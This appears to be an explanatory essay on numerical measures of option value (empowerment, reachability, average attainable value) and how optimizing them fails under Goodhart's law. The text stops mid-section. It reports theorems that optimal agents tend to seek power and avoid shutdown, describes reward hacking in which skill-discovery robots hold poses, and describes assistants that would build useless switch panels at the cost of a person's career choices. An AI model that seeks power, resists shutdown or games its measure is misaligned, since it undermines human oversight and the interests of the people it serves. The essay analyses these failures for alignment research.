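# What goes wrong when measured option value and reachability are maximized

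## How open options are measured, and why anyone would measure them

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open, given that the person who holds it may later want something else or learn something new. Some writers on advanced AI have proposed it as a sign that things have gone well, since people in a good future would still have many options and few changes would be irreversible. Researchers have developed numerical measures of it, mostly with tools from information theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, error and reward), and some have built systems that act to raise these scores. Most of the problems start with such systems, because a score that tracks freedom fairly closely when people only read it can stop tracking it once a strong optimizer is used to raise it.

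The argument for counting options is that nobody can list everything people value, or will value after more thought, so a future in which they can still change course looks safer than one in which they can't. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the word "viatopia" for a halfway stage from which society is likely to go on to one of the best futures open to it. One can often recognize such a stage without being able to describe the future it leads to, just as a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still know that a good education keeps options open. As practical measures, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes delaying decisions about who governs space and making new global agreements explicitly temporary.

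Options, unlike values, also seem countable. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* draws the boldest conclusion from this: a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values but "simply needs to empower us", since wealth, health, knowledge and influence help with nearly any long-term goal.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* disputes a narrower claim, that humanity should survive partly because survivors could later choose to stop existing if the future turned out terrible. The inhabitants of such a world would probably lack the ability or the motivation to make that choice. The objection seems right, and it also applies to smaller cases, because an option is worth something only if someone is in a position to use it.

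### The vocabulary

An agent is the person or machine that makes the choices. A state describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the model includes. In a maze, it might be just the square the agent occupies. An action is a move available to the agent in a given state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either with certainty or with set probabilities. A discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a prize two steps away is worth 0.81 times as much as the same prize now.

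A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely possibilities takes two such questions, or two bits, and identifying one of N takes log₂ N bits. When one answer is more likely than the other, the answer carries less information on average. Entropy, the general measure of uncertainty, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum runs over all outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

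### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted one quantity that could stand in for the many specific things creatures seek. Sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a bank account have little in common physically, but more of any of them means more possibilities. They also had a precedent in Othello, where players had improved their strategy when they learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

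Counting available actions won't quite do, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. So Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a communication channel. The agent puts a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, in at one end, and n steps later a sensor reading S comes out at the other. The mutual information between the two is

I(Aⁿ; S) = H(S) − H(S | Aⁿ),

that is, the uncertainty about the reading, less whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows what the agent did. Empowerment is the largest value this can take:

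𝔈 = max I(Aⁿ; S), over all probability distributions on the action sequences.

Empowerment is zero when nothing the agent does makes a perceptible difference. The action distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to score the state. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this distribution does not model what the agent will do, and that the formula contains no goal.

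Where every action has one certain result, empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field. Four buttons that light four different lamps give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, the score drops to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a robot operates four doors for a person. One door is too small for the person and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening all four adds nothing over opening the two useful ones.

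Noise can lower the score by a much larger percentage than the error rate. A two-way switch that does the opposite of what its user wants 10% of the time scores about 0.53 bits if the user flips it up or down with equal odds. The result has an entropy of 1 bit, and someone who saw which way the switch was flipped would still have 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. If the switch fails just as often but visibly, such as by tripping a fuse, the score is 0.9 bits, because a visible failure can't be mistaken for the result of the other setting.

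The standard demonstration is a maze of 10 by 10 squares in which a walker can step in four directions or stay put. Over the 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on the starting square, or from about 11 to 46 reachable squares. Squares with high scores also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so a local count gave some information about the whole maze. Salge and colleagues caution that this can't hold in general, since the environment may be different just past the last step counted.

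### Reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, came to the subject from a different worry. A robot that carries a box across a room may smash a vase on the way, simply because nobody thought to mention vases. They wanted a general way to express how hard it would be to get from the present state x to some other state y, and defined reachability as

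R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ], over all policies,

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over whatever chance is involved. If the policy never arrives, N is infinite and the term is zero. A state reaches itself with a score of 1. A state three certain steps away, at γ = 0.9, has reachability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

The formula combines the probability of arriving and the speed of arrival into one number, and the discount factor γ determines how much speed counts. Suppose there is also a shortcut that reaches the destination in one step with probability 0.85 and otherwise makes it permanently unreachable. The shortcut scores 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is higher than the safe route's score, so the best policy under this measure is to take the shortcut, with a 15% chance of losing the destination forever, to save two steps. With γ = 1, speed has no effect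 and reachability is the highest achievable probability of ever arriving, so the safe route is better, with a score of 1 compared with 0.85.

Each value of R covers only one destination, so a score for openness in general is an average of R over many destinations. Krakovna and colleagues calculate this average and then compare the result with a baseline state, and this comparison has consequences of its own.

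### Average attainable value

Reaching a state matters more when somebody wants to be there, and a third measure therefore asks how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent a goal by a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. (This R is unrelated to the R of reachability; the clash is the literature's.) Write V for the largest discounted total of reward that any policy can collect from state s under that goal. Then

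average attainable value of s = E[V(s, γ)], over goals drawn from a distribution D.

Two defects led them to adjust it. The total includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, over which it has no control, and the total tends to grow without bound as γ approaches 1. Their corrected version, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave scores 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places scores 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. A state with k such places scores k/(k + 1).

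The three measures reward extra options at very different rates. Imagine a world with a hundred possible outcomes and an agent at a fork, able to reach k of them in one certain step each and obliged to stay where it lands. With γ = 0.9 for reachability, and uniform rewards for the last column:

| Outcomes within reach (k) | Empowerment, bits | Reachability, averaged over all 100 outcomes | Average attainable value (POWER) |
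|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.036 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.090 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.900 | 0.990 |

Going from ten outcomes to a hundred doubles empowerment and multiplies average reachability by ten, but changes average attainable value by 0.08. A designer who picks one of these measures is therefore also deciding how much the ninety extra outcomes are worth.

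The last column depends heavily on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues note that a distribution that rewards only the dead end gives the dead end the top score. They address this with a symmetry argument. When the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the richer state scores at least as high for most distributions, where "most" means at least half of all reshufflings of the rewards among the states. This supports a claim about tendencies but doesn't establish which goals to put in the average for actual people.

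The measures are related but not interchangeable. Krakovna and colleagues note that attainable value reproduces reachability under certain conditions if each state has its own goal, worth 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how closely two such scores agree when neither is being optimized. They generated 1,000 random one-step environments of 50 states each and ranked the states both by empowerment and by a score that rises as the person's possible goals become more attainable. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would be the same order and 0 no relation. Every outcome in those environments was also a possible goal, which favored agreement.

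### Whose options, how far ahead, in what description

The formulas leave open whose options to count, and that choice can reverse what a high score means. Turner and colleagues computed the AI's options. Their theorems show that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which includes avoiding shutdown, and they present this as a warning. A high score for the AI is therefore a danger sign, even though a high score for people looks like success. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) build their own metric from the goals that humans could attain. They observe that the earlier penalties based on reachability and attainable value measure what the agent's actions close off for the agent itself. Such a penalty benefits people only to the extent that their options overlap with the agent's.

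Measuring only one person's options ignores the effects on other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56% of procedurally generated environments, according to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. Measuring everyone's options requires deciding how to add them up, and information theory doesn't determine whose empowerment should take priority when they conflict. Salge and colleagues describe such conflicts in situations much like zero-sum games, where one agent's empowerment can rise only if another's falls.

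The score also depends on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead one counts. Salge and colleagues remark that with a horizon of one step, a walker shut in a room whose walls are a step away scores the same as a walker in an open field. With a horizon of a hundred steps, every square of the maze can be reached from every other, so they all score log₂ 100 (6.64 bits). Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because for an agent that can do anything, no place is better than any other. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon, n, is arbitrary, and give a small world in which one state's score alternates between odd and even n without converging. They prefer a discount factor, γ, but its value also has to be chosen and can change the result greatly. A state fifty steps away has reachability 0.005 at γ = 0.9 and 0.605 at γ = 0.99.

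An assistant that tries to increase another agent's choices can obstruct that agent if its horizon is too short. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* recounts an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase the choices of another agent, the leader, without knowing what the leader wanted. With a long enough horizon, the assistant moved aside and let the leader walk down a tunnel to a reward, but with a shorter one it blocked the leader's path because the tunnel itself offered few choices.

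The least visible choice is how to describe the world. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. These count as one option if the state records only which page lies open, but as two if it also records what the reader feels and sees while turning. This choice can outweigh everything else. In one of their early experiments, which Salge and colleagues retell, a walker can push a box around a grid. Every square has the same empowerment when the walker's sensors register only its own position, but the squares near the box score higher when the sensors also register the box, even though the walker's effect on the world is the same. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a "sensor", a matrix that selects which components of the future state count.

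Anyone measuring an agent's options also has to choose whether to use the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the first measure objective empowerment and the second subjective empowerment. The two differ whenever the agent's beliefs are wrong. For example, a prisoner who wrongly believes the door is locked has more objective than subjective empowerment.

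### Reading the number, limiting with it, maximizing it

How people use the number matters at least as much as how they define it. A quantity that people only read is an indicator, but it becomes a target once a system acts to raise it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure which becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it stood for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a figure that an analyst can compute from the logs of a deployed system, partly from how often users get what they wanted. They warn, "Rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement," and offer the figure strictly as a monitor.

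A designer can also use the number as a limit and forbid any action that takes it below some threshold. That works when one knows exactly what the system must avoid. As a general rule it is too rigid, and Krakovna and colleagues explain why with an omelette. A robot that must never make its starting state unreachable can't break an egg, however much anyone wants breakfast. They replace the ban with a price,

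total reward = r − β × d,

where r is the reward for the task, d is the loss of reachability (or another measure of deviation) and β sets how much the loss costs. With a sensible β the robot walks around the vase and still breaks the eggs. But the score now sits inside the quantity that the robot maximizes, so a penalty is already a target, one that the task reward can outweigh.

Du and colleagues went the whole way and rewarded an assistant for raising a person's empowerment:

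R = R_original + c × 𝔈_human,

with R_original for general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c for the weight on the person's options. Their reason was practical. Assistants usually try to infer what a person wants, and they can infer wrongly. In one test a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with heavy blocks on all four sides, and the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that guessed at goals succeeded in every trial when it had two candidates to choose from and one was correct. When the correct goal was missing from its list it succeeded in 55% of trials, and when every square was a candidate, in 50%; in the failures it typically parked a block on the very square the person was trying to reach. The assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials with no idea of the goal, though its person needed 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 with the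 well-informed guesser.

These worlds are small enough that an assistant can compute empowerment by sampling a thousand futures and counting where they end. For harder tasks, Du and colleagues substituted the variance of the end states, which takes less computation. With this substitute, a simulated person trapped in a corner of the grid took an average of 8.79 steps to reach the goal instead of 5.24, and the success rate fell from 100% to 99% because the inaccurate score occasionally led the assistant to put a block on the goal.

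## Why the measure and the value of having options come apart under pressure

In the small grids where Du and colleagues tested their assistant, a person who could reach more squares was usually also better able to reach the right one. Whether this holds in larger worlds depends on how much an extra option is worth to the person who has it, which decision theory defines without counting options.

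Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a menu now and a single item from it later. Such people may have a preference for flexibility: a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined can be strictly better than either alone. That makes sense for someone who doesn't yet know what they will want. The value of a menu is then the value of its best item, averaged over the tastes the person might turn out to have:

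V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s),

where A is the menu, p(s) is the probability that the person ends up with tastes s, and u(x, s) is what item x is worth to someone with those tastes. The maximum runs over the items in A.

Suppose someone books a vacation a year ahead and is equally likely to want the sea or the mountains when the time comes. A beach house is worth 10 if they want the sea and 2 if they want the mountains, and a cabin is the reverse. Either booking alone is worth 6 on average, but a ticket that leaves both open is worth 10, so the flexibility is worth 4. Adding an identical second beach house leaves the value at 10. So does adding a city hotel worth 5 in either mood, which is perfectly pleasant but would never be the best choice. (The formula assumes that extra items never hurt. Someone trying to quit smoking might pay to have fewer options.)

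### Value levels off while counts keep rising

If n options have independent worths, uniform between 0 and 1, the expected worth of the best one follows the same n/(n + 1) curve as Turner and colleagues' POWER. Going from ten options to a thousand raises this expected worth only from 0.91 to 0.999, while the logarithm of the count rises from 3.3 to 10 bits. Adding more options would keep raising the logarithm without limit, but could raise the expected worth by at most another 0.001.

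The gap is even wider at the margin. The eleventh option adds 0.0076 to the expected best and 0.14 bits to the log-count, while the 1,001st adds a millionth and 0.0014 bits. A bit gained from the 1,001st option therefore adds about an eightieth as much value as a bit gained from the eleventh.

Duplicate options widen the gap between the measure and the value. Ten different things in a hundred copies each are worth 0.91, the same as the ten things alone, but a naive count of the thousand options still gives 10 bits. POWER correctly levels off as options are added, but it counts copies as new options if the goals it averages over give each copy a separate random reward. In that case, adding a second, indistinguishable dead end raises the score from 0.5 to 0.67.

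### Four ways a proxy fails

The gap between the measure and the value of having options matters little while people only read the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and it distinguishes four kinds.

In regressional Goodhart, the option with the highest score tends to disappoint because its score is partly error. Imagine a relocation service that ranks 500 towns by the estimated number of careers open to a newcomer. The top town probably ranks first partly because its estimate is too high. If the true differences and the errors are both normally distributed and equally spread out, about half of the winner's lead over the average town is error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests correcting for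 this with a Bayes estimate, which pulls each score toward what is typical. Often this lowers expectations without changing the ranking, but it can also change the choice. In one of the paper's examples, the true value has a spread of about 1 around 0, and the score is off by exactly 10, up or down with equal odds. A score of −8 is then a better pick than a score of 11, because the true values are almost certainly 2 and 1.

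Extremal Goodhart occurs when the highest scores on a measure come from conditions unlike those in which anyone checked its relationship to the value. In ordinary towns, the number of job openings within an hour's travel may be a fair guide to how easily people can change careers. But the town with the highest number in a national register might be one where a temp agency posts every shift as a separate vacancy. A search for the highest number would then select a town whose count reflects how shifts are posted rather than how easily people can change careers, even though nobody there is cheating.

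Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the measure. Schools with many teachers tend to list many courses, so the length of the catalogue is evidence of how much a student can learn there. An administrator who adds course titles but hires no teachers lengthens the catalogue without increasing how much students can learn.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. If a government pays insurers according to how many plans they offer, an insurer can sell one plan under twenty names. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases with incentives like this "cobra effects", after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

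According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial, so a test under weak optimization may reveal no problem. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because error alone only makes the chosen option worse than it looked. That option can still be the best available, and choosing more strictly can still help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful or stronger optimization always worse.

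### Why the largest errors matter most

We can write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. Optimizing means keeping only the candidates with the highest M. We want to know how the average G of the remaining candidates changes as the cutoff gets stricter.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this depends heavily on the tails, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy one. The standard heavy tail is a power law, in which doubling the value always divides its frequency by about the same factor. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves closely related results in a study of how developers train language models on learned scores. Both papers mostly assume that the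 error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption.

| Goal | Error | Relation between them | Average goal as selection gets stricter | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Independent | Rises, then stays flat | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Independent | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
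| No upper limit | Tail lighter than any exponential | Independent | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Tail much lighter than the error's | Heavy tail | Independent | Ends at the average without selection | Kwa and colleagues |
| Normal | Normal, less spread out than the goal | Any correlation | Rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential | Power law | Largest errors where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
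| No lower limit | Power law | Heavier tail where the goal is worse | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

In the flat case, the error is exponential and therefore memoryless, so if it exceeds some amount, the expected excess beyond that amount is always the same. Once the threshold is higher than the goal alone could reach, raising it further selects only for larger errors. With an average error of 0.1, the average goal is 0.90 whether one keeps the top 10% of candidates or only the top one in a million.

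Power-law errors are worse because a candidate that needs a larger error to pass the threshold tends to exceed it by more. Bad candidates need larger errors than good ones, so those that pass tend to score higher. With a typical exponent of 3.5 and a threshold of 4, a perfect candidate that passes scores 6 on average, and a worthless one scores 6.67. Among candidates that pass, a higher score is therefore evidence of a worse candidate. At extreme thresholds this pattern fades because the errors are so large that how well a candidate meets the goal makes no difference to whether it passes. The candidates that pass are then no better than a random draw.

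El-Mhamdi and Hoang use their results to suggest how strictly one can safely select when the errors have thick tails. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, one can select no more strictly than about the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and keeping the top 1% would require 0.99995. Selection can be much stricter when the errors are normal. They estimate that if the error is a fifth as spread out as the goal, the measure stays useful down to about the top one in 270,000.

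They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the measure becomes less and less informative about differences among the survivors but the goal keeps rising. They also use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum. By that definition, the power-law case with an independent error is only weak, since the goal returns to its average but no lower.

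### What changes when error and goal are related

For normal distributions, very little changes. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average goal above a high threshold m is approximately

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the goal rises by 0.8 for each unit of threshold if c = 0, by 0.71 if c = 0.25 and by 1 if c = −0.25. This factor can be negative only if a + c is negative, in which case the measure and the goal are already negatively correlated in ordinary data, where someone could notice. So with normal distributions, a measure that works well in testing never reverses at higher thresholds.

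Under other distributions, selecting on the measure can lower the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the goal averages 1 and candidates with a low goal tend to have large errors, so a high measure mostly picks out candidates with a low goal. They report that the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which contradicts the simple rule that heavy tails are the danger. Part of this comes from comparing equal thresholds, because a threshold of 10 is a much stricter cut when large errors are rarer. The tail makes almost no difference if one compares equal fractions instead. Keeping the top 1% gives an average goal of about 0.01 in every version, so the goal falls because of the link between low goals and large errors.

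Light-tailed error can still cause this failure when it depends on a candidate's true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true value is normally distributed with a spread of 1. Only candidates within 1 of the average are scored with error, which is normal with a spread of 2. The best candidates are therefore scored accurately, while some mediocre ones score far above their true value. At a high enough threshold, nearly all the selected candidates are mediocre ones with inflated scores, whose true value can't exceed 1. If the error were equally light-tailed but independent of true value, the average true value of the selected candidates would grow without limit as the threshold rose.

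*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for the turning point in a similar situation. A language model writes n answers and a scoring model picks one. The scores of right and wrong answers are both normal, but right answers score higher on average and wrong answers vary more. More samples help at first and eventually hurt, with the crossover at roughly

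n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ is the average score, σ its spread, and the letters c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. If the averages differ by 2, it comes at about 3,000. So a modest improvement in the scorer postpones the trouble a great deal without removing it.

Some evidence suggests that errors related to the goal matter in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open scoring models, partly on 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors were independent of the goal, heavy optimization should then have been safe, yet earlier experiments by other researchers had found that it degraded true quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between the error and the goal probably explains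 this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that feedback can make a measure misleading even when it correlates well with the goal. They simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes drift toward what they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate had a true score of 56,539, while the one with the highest measured score had a true score of 986.

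### Where option counts belong

None of these theorems is about option counts, so assigning option counts to one of the cases is an inference. The value side looks bounded, for the reason given by n/(n + 1). The error side looks open-ended, because an optimizer can manufacture error. Every independent two-way switch doubles the number of states in a world, whether or not anybody cares how it is set. In bits, the doublings add up:

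log-count = log₂(real options) + number of idle switches.

The score is the sum of a goal, the real options, and an error, the idle switches. Suppose a planner chooses among designs that other people drew up for other reasons, and designs become, say, ten times rarer with each additional idle switch. The error then has a roughly exponential distribution, which gives the flat case. Selecting harder for the score at first yields designs with more real options, but later yields only more idle switches.

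The raw number of states has a power-law tail in the same world. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which designs rank highest, since the design with the most states also has the highest logarithm. The choice of scale does matter when a system averages scores over uncertain outcomes, because a tiny chance of an astronomical raw count could outweigh everything else.

A system that builds things does worse than one that chooses among existing designs, because each switch it builds uses material that could have made a real option. Suppose a builder has twenty units of material and can use each to make either one real option, with independent uniform worth, or one idle switch. Twenty real options score 4.3 bits and are worth 0.95. The highest possible score is 19 bits, which the builder can reach with two real options and eighteen switches, worth 0.67, or with one real option and nineteen switches,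 worth 0.5. Error and goal are now negatively related, so the theorems that assume independence are too optimistic. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that empowerment is unusually hard to Goodhart.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also reach a pessimistic conclusion, but they assume that true reward is bounded and do not rely on tails. They prove a minimum for how many bits of information about people's real preferences a target must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. The minimum is inversely proportional to the chance that an agent could bring about any particular outcome, so it is enormous in a complicated world, where that chance is tiny. A count of options is attractive because it requires almost no information about what people prefer, so it falls far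 short of this minimum. But the main proof assumes that the worth of one outcome is unrelated to the worth of another. Defenders of option counts would reject that assumption, because their case is that outcomes with more options tend to be better. A second version of the proof lets outcomes within a group have the same worth, but still assumes that the worth of one group is unrelated to the worth of another.

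The inference about option counts could fail in several ways, most interestingly if an option's worth has no upper limit. If the worth of each option follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of ten is worth 2.9 on average and the best of a thousand is worth 7.5. Each doubling of the number of options adds very close to 0.69, so the log-count would be almost exactly the right measure for independent options. If the distribution has a heavier tail, as perhaps in a search for new drugs where one candidate in thousands is worth more than all the rest, the log-count would understate the value of more options. Everyday choices such as where to live or what to eat seem closer to the case where worth is bounded, but that is a guess about people.

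It would also fail if the measure ignored idle switches, or if they were hard to make. Capping the score is a cruder remedy. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic result they prove, but that a cap can also hide real differences, as when a trading system's score no longer registers huge gains and losses. A cap also doesn't prevent ordinary declines in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example with bounded scores in which true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 as selection increases, then falls toward 0.10 because the highest score belongs to a rare, poor output. If the score instead overrates an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start. For bounded scores, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) redefines a heavy tail as a large share of candidates close to the maximum. For a capped option count, one would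 therefore want to know how many of the plans near the cap offer real options.

The last possibility is that the optimization pressure stays light. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call "Goldilocks' law": under a mild condition, even a target with very little information about people's preferences can improve on the starting point if the agent optimizes it weakly enough. The difficulty is knowing how weakly. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because finding the error's tail would require a formal statement of the true goal. They regard strong Goodhart as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. For option counts, unlike most proxies, we know an easy way to produce the error, but we can't locate the breaking point from that.

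Someone who can observe results has a better chance of telling whether the measure still tracks value. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes a test of whether the candidates with the highest scores still have the highest true value. The test uses only the ranking of the scores, so it gives the same answer for a count and for its logarithm. It also needs labeled outcomes, so applying it to options would require finding out what the people who had them could actually do.

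## Raising the count with trivial and duplicate options

Adding idle switches is the simplest way to raise an option count, and only a few are needed. For empowerment, simple arithmetic is enough to work out the highest score possible in any world and an easily built device that reaches it.

### The ceiling on empowerment

Empowerment has a ceiling because actions can't carry more information into the future than they contain. Someone with A actions to choose from at each of T steps can produce Aᵀ different sequences. Mutual information is the same from either end, so we can write it from the side of the actions:

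I(actions; S) = H(actions) − H(actions | S).

The second term is never negative, and the first is largest when all the sequences are equally likely. Therefore

𝔈 ≤ log₂(Aᵀ) = T × log₂ A.

A world reaches this ceiling if its final state is enough to identify the exact sequence of actions that produced it. A device that only records actions meets this condition. Suppose a box has ten keys and a memory that stores the last five presses. There are 100,000 possible sequences and each leaves a different memory, so the box scores 5 × log₂ 10 = 16.6 bits. Nobody reads the memory and the keys do nothing else, but no world in which a person has ten actions and five steps can score higher, including one where the keys run a city.

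With five actions and five steps, a square in the maze could score at most 5 × log₂ 5 = 11.6 bits, about twice what the best square scored. If the maze walker carried a pad that recorded each command, and the state included the pad, every square would score 11.6 bits and the scores would no longer contain any information about the maze.

Human memory is a recorder of this kind. If the state includes a person's memories and they can remember their last five moves, their count is already at its maximum, whether or not they are in prison.

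### Twenty switches or eight careers

A recorder is harmless until it competes with something that matters. Suppose a person can choose among eight careers, which counts as 3 bits, and an assistant could use the same resources to build a panel of twenty two-way switches connected to nothing. The panel has 1,048,576 settings, or 20 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would build the panel, and the person would lose the choice of careers. The same would happen with only four switches, since 4 bits is more than 3.

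The assistant might give up the careers even if it could keep both them and the panel. Suppose the person acts twenty times within the horizon and has two possible actions each time. The score can then be at most 20 bits, and the panel alone reaches that maximum. Keeping the careers would add nothing to the score, so the assistant has no reason to spend any effort on them.

The other measures have the same problem. If every outcome has its own random reward, Turner and colleagues' POWER is 8/9, or 0.889, for the eight careers and 0.999999 for the panel. For reachability, suppose the person can combine any career with any setting of the panel. This world has 8,388,608 states, and with γ = 1 they are all fully reachable. Losing the choice of career leaves an eighth of the states reachable, so average reachability falls by 0.875. Jamming four of the switches leaves a sixteenth, so it falls by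 0.9375. A robot penalized for lost reachability would therefore choose to take away the person's choice of career over jamming four switches that do nothing.

These cases are hypothetical. The assistants that Du and colleagues tested could not build a panel. The nearest experimental evidence comes from simulated robots that maximize a quantity closely related to empowerment.

### Robots that learned to strike poses

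Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN that teaches a robot many behaviors without giving it any task. At the start of each episode the robot receives a random label z, which stands for a "skill", and a second network tries to guess the label from the states that the robot visits. The robot's reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

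where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label and q(z | s) is the probability that the second network assigns to it after seeing state s. The robot thus earns more when its behavior gives away which skill it is performing. On average this pushes up the mutual information between skills and states. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that one can read it as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are its skills.

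This objective also has a low maximum, because the mutual information can't exceed log N with N equally likely skills. In a grid world with two skills, one that wanders around the top half and one that wanders around the bottom half already reach the maximum of log 2, or one bit. The mutual information term doesn't reward them for differing any further.

The designers warned that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They added a reward for acting as randomly as possible, so that skills would need some distance between them to stay recognizable. They also gave the second network states instead of actions as input, since an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move. A recorder would undo this precaution, because it turns every action into a state. The first results were encouraging. A simulated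 cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips, and a four-legged robot called Ant learned to jump and to walk along curved paths, though never in a straight line.

DIAYN did worse in later tests. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained it on Ant with a continuous range of skills instead of the 2018 work's fixed list. The robot stood in place and took up different postures. They explain that mutual information doesn't change when the states are rescaled, so postures a few degrees apart can score as much as destinations far apart. Infinitely many solutions reach the maximum, and training tends to find the easiest, which for Ant can mean encoding the skill in its joint angles.

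Park and colleagues measured how far the robots' final states were from their initial ones. On both Ant and the cheetah, robots trained with DIAYN, or with a related method called DADS, changed their state less than a robot that moved at random. On a course where the cheetah has to jump hurdles, both methods scored lower after 2 million episodes of training than after 500,000. Park and colleagues attribute this mainly to the objective rewarding predictable behavior, since a robot that holds still is easy to identify. This is a small but fairly clear case of more optimization making a measure of variety less useful.

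Their repair, known as LSD, measures distance. A network φ assigns each state a point on a map, and the robot earns a reward for moving across the map in the direction that its label z indicates:

maximize E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)) · z], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

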